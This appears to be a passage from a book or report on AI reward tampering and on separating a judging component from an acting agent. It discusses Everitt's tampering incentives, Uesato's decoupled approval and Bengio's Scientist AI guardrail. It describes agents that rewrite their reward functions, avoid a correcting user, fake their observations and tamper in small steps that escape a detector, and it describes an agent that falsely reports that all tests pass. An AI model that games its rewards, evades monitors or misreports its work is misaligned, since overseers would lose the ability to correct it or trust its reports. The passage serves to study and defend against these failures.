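Everitt and colleagues distinguish between changing the reward function and corrupting the information it receives. Their example of the first is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. The agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent uses these squares to make both objects valuable, then collects both.

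The remedy is for the agent to judge all future states by its current reward function. At time k, it replaces

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) with Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ),

where Sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. Changing a later reward function no longer adds anything to the total.

However, the agent may foresee that a corrected reward function would change its later actions, and so protect its current one. In the grid, this agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its current reward function will guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

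Corrupted information is closer to the problem of self-assessment, and Ring and Orseau's delusion box is an extreme example. One solution is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on its raw observations. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera knows it put the picture there, so its belief about the diamonds doesn't change and it gets no extra reward.

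The agent might then gain by corrupting whatever produces its beliefs. Designers can prevent this by having the agent evaluate its plans with its current predictive model and ignore the effect of later changes to that model. Everitt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, an agent designed this way has no reason to influence the model.

The level of confidence required for the reward still matters. Suppose the shop's agent gives its fix a 70 percent chance of working and could run a conclusive test. If it earns 1 point for being more than 60 percent confident that the fix works, it gets 1 point without the test and an average of 0.7 with it, so it does better by skipping the test. If it must be more than 95 percent confident, it gets nothing without the test and an average of 0.7 with it. A reward that requires clear evidence of success therefore gives the agent a reason to look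 for that evidence.

Such a reward would have encouraged the shop's agent to get the missing database running and given it nothing for writing that all tests pass. But it would depend on measuring the agent's beliefs accurately, and the probes in the phone experiments were far from perfect.

The diagrams also show what an agent has reason to do when it plans, and they represent its predictive model separately from its choice of actions. In a language model, reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights for both. Training could therefore raise a belief-based reward by making the model more optimistic, even if the model never plans to tamper. Everitt and colleagues present their ideas as design principles that researchers still had to turn into practical algorithms.

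### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) built and tested an algorithm called decoupled approval in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. In ordinary training, the agent is scored on the action it takes, so an action that corrupts the score can benefit from the corruption. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to score the other. The supervisor scores that action for its overall consequences, so the agent learns to choose the action with the best immediate score rather than plan for later scores.

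Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of k in situation s, and let c be the amount by which the agent's actual action distorts the recorded score. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

α [δ(s, k) + c] ∇ log π(k | s),

where α is the step size and π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses k. Since c depends on a and not on k, its average effect is

E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0.

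The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so training can't raise them all at once. The distortion adds noise but doesn't push the policy toward tampering.

For example, suppose the supervisor gives honest work 1 point and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 points to whatever score the system records. In ordinary training, honest work earns 1 point and tampering earns 10. With decoupled approval, if the agent tampers 10 percent of the time, the recorded score for either action rises by 1 point on average. Honest work then scores 2 and tampering scores 1, so honest work keeps its true lead of 1 point.

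Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by moving them. A neural network trained on the true rewards stood in for the human supervisor.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
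| Same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards that tampering can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with decoupled approval disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from them. Most of the improvement came from using approval without long-term planning. Agents that received approval for the action they took didn't seek out the blocks, but they tampered with them when they came across them. Decoupling removed most of that tampering. With another learning algorithm, it reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent.

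The detector caught all of the tampering by an ordinary agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. An agent trained to satisfy a monitor of its reports could likewise learn to write false reports that the monitor misses.

Decoupled approval would probably not have stopped the shop's agent. The proof assumes that a distortion affects the score for every question equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score specifically for questions about themselves. A false report can work similarly, because a supervisor may believe "all tests pass" as easily in a proposed message as in a finished one. A supervisor who compares the report with the transcript would reject it in either case.

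The method would be more useful against an agent that alters a log before someone grades its work. The supervisor would judge the alteration itself, and the agent would get no credit for any approval the false log later brought. But it is harder to judge actions the agent never takes. The agents in the experiment also needed roughly 100 million training steps.

### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a judging part that has no goals. This "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates explanations for data, and an inference machine that uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. It would learn from a fixed body of data, without rewards for the effects of its answers, and keep no memory between questions. A developer could use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from an agent's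 proposed action and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

The Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote X" as an observation, and X as only one of its possible causes, along with others such as the writer's intentions. The shop agent's message would therefore establish only that the agent wrote "all tests pass". Since the record also contains the database error, the predictor should assign a very low probability to the tests having passed. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' decision models often failed to separate a claim from its truth when they relied on a logged success over the current screen.

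A system that checked outgoing messages with such a predictor would probably have blocked the claim about the tests. The claim to have fixed the double charge is harder to judge, because the predictor might give it a 70 percent chance of being true, and someone would still have to decide whether that was enough or run a better test. *AI Safety* (2026), discussing an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch, recommends combining the predictor with independent verification.

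Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the theory further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require that training never reward or select a predictor for the consequences of using its predictions. Developers could not choose between saved versions of the predictor based on how accurate they were after release, because that might favour a version that makes the world easier to predict.

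The paper then proves that, under its assumptions,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training begins to favour some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. The paper argues that C and R should be small but does not measure them.

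This result covers harms that require large or coordinated errors in the predictor's judgements of risk. One wrong verdict about a test suite is not that kind of error, and the paper excludes honest mistakes. The paper also lists requirements for separating claims from facts but doesn't give a finished algorithm. So the proof provides little evidence about how accurately the predictor would judge a coding agent's work.

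LawZero is developing the system. Yoshua Bengio launched the organisation in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026, LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which it would use to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). The system was therefore still under development, and the 2026 paper contains proofs and requirements but no experiments with a trained predictor.

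### Choosing what to investigate

A predictor can judge only from the evidence it has, and choosing what evidence to collect is goal-directed. If the acting part chooses, it can pick tests it expects to pass, as Greenblatt's agents may have done. If the judging part chooses, it gains a way to influence the world, and it might choose evidence that is easy to predict.

Bengio and colleagues reply in their 2025 proposal that the system can favour experiments with high expected information gain, those expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Suppose again that the shop agent's fix has a 70 percent chance of working. Adding an item to a basket and checking the total would show whether it worked. A narrow test of one function would be less informative, because it would pass 95 percent of the time if the fix works and 80 percent of the time if it doesn't.

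| Test | Chance of a pass | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow test of one function | 90.5% | 0.04 bits |
| Checking a real basket | 70% | 0.88 bits |

An agent whose goal is a passing verdict should choose the narrow test over the basket. The basket should be the choice of a system whose goal is to gain information, since that goal doesn't favour either verdict.

Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with a reason to learn its user's preferences might interrogate the user by force. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a system might tamper with its sources of information, and suggest having it plan experiments for a hypothetical world that its own computations can't affect. These dangers seem remote when the job is to choose tests for a shop's website. In that case, the owner could set the question, the judging part could propose the tests, and ordinary software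 could run them.

### The same model in both parts

Training a second frontier model is expensive, so developers may build the judge and the agent from the same model. The short-term plan for the Scientist AI is to adapt an existing frontier model. A judge built from the same model as the agent could share the agent's mistakes and optimism. Kaddour and colleagues' assessors had no stake in the patches they judged, yet they were still overconfident. Separation can therefore remove a motive to overrate the work without making the judge accurate. Reviewing the work in a fresh session has the same limitation.

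A developer can correct a uniform bias by adjusting the judge's estimates to fit past results. This adjustment doesn't help when the judge and the agent misunderstand the same requirement, because the judge's estimates don't distinguish wrong work from correct work.

In the long term, Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor from scratch so that it doesn't inherit human-like goals from a model trained to imitate people. But they say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. An adapted copy of the agent's own model may meet that requirement, but it may also share the agent's errors. A predictor trained from scratch may have different errors, but it would first have to become as capable as the best agents.

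Giving a judge better evidence may help more than using a different model as the judge. In Sanayei and colleagues' comparison, judges built on a single model did far better when they could inspect the final state than when they had only the agent's response. However, the agent's model came from a different developer than the judges' model, so the comparison doesn't show how well this works when the judge and the agent share a base model.

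### The cost of separation

A separate judge may lack information the agent gained while doing the work. Training judging and acting separately may also make the judge worse, which may have happened in Damani and colleagues' experiments.

A cautious guardrail would also block good work. If the shop's owner required a 90 percent chance of success, the guardrail would reject every fix with a 70 percent chance, although most of those fixes would work. Better tests would reduce this loss, but they take time to write and run.

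In the apple-collecting experiment, the agent with decoupled approval scored 13.7, about 7 percent less than the agent with secure rewards and far more than the ordinary agent that could tamper with its feedback. But the simulated supervisor knew the task well, and human supervisors of long coding projects would make more mistakes.

A system could also consult the judge only before the agent takes an action that is hard to reverse or tells a user that the work is finished. For the shop, that could mean one check before the agent publishes its fix and another before it sends its report.
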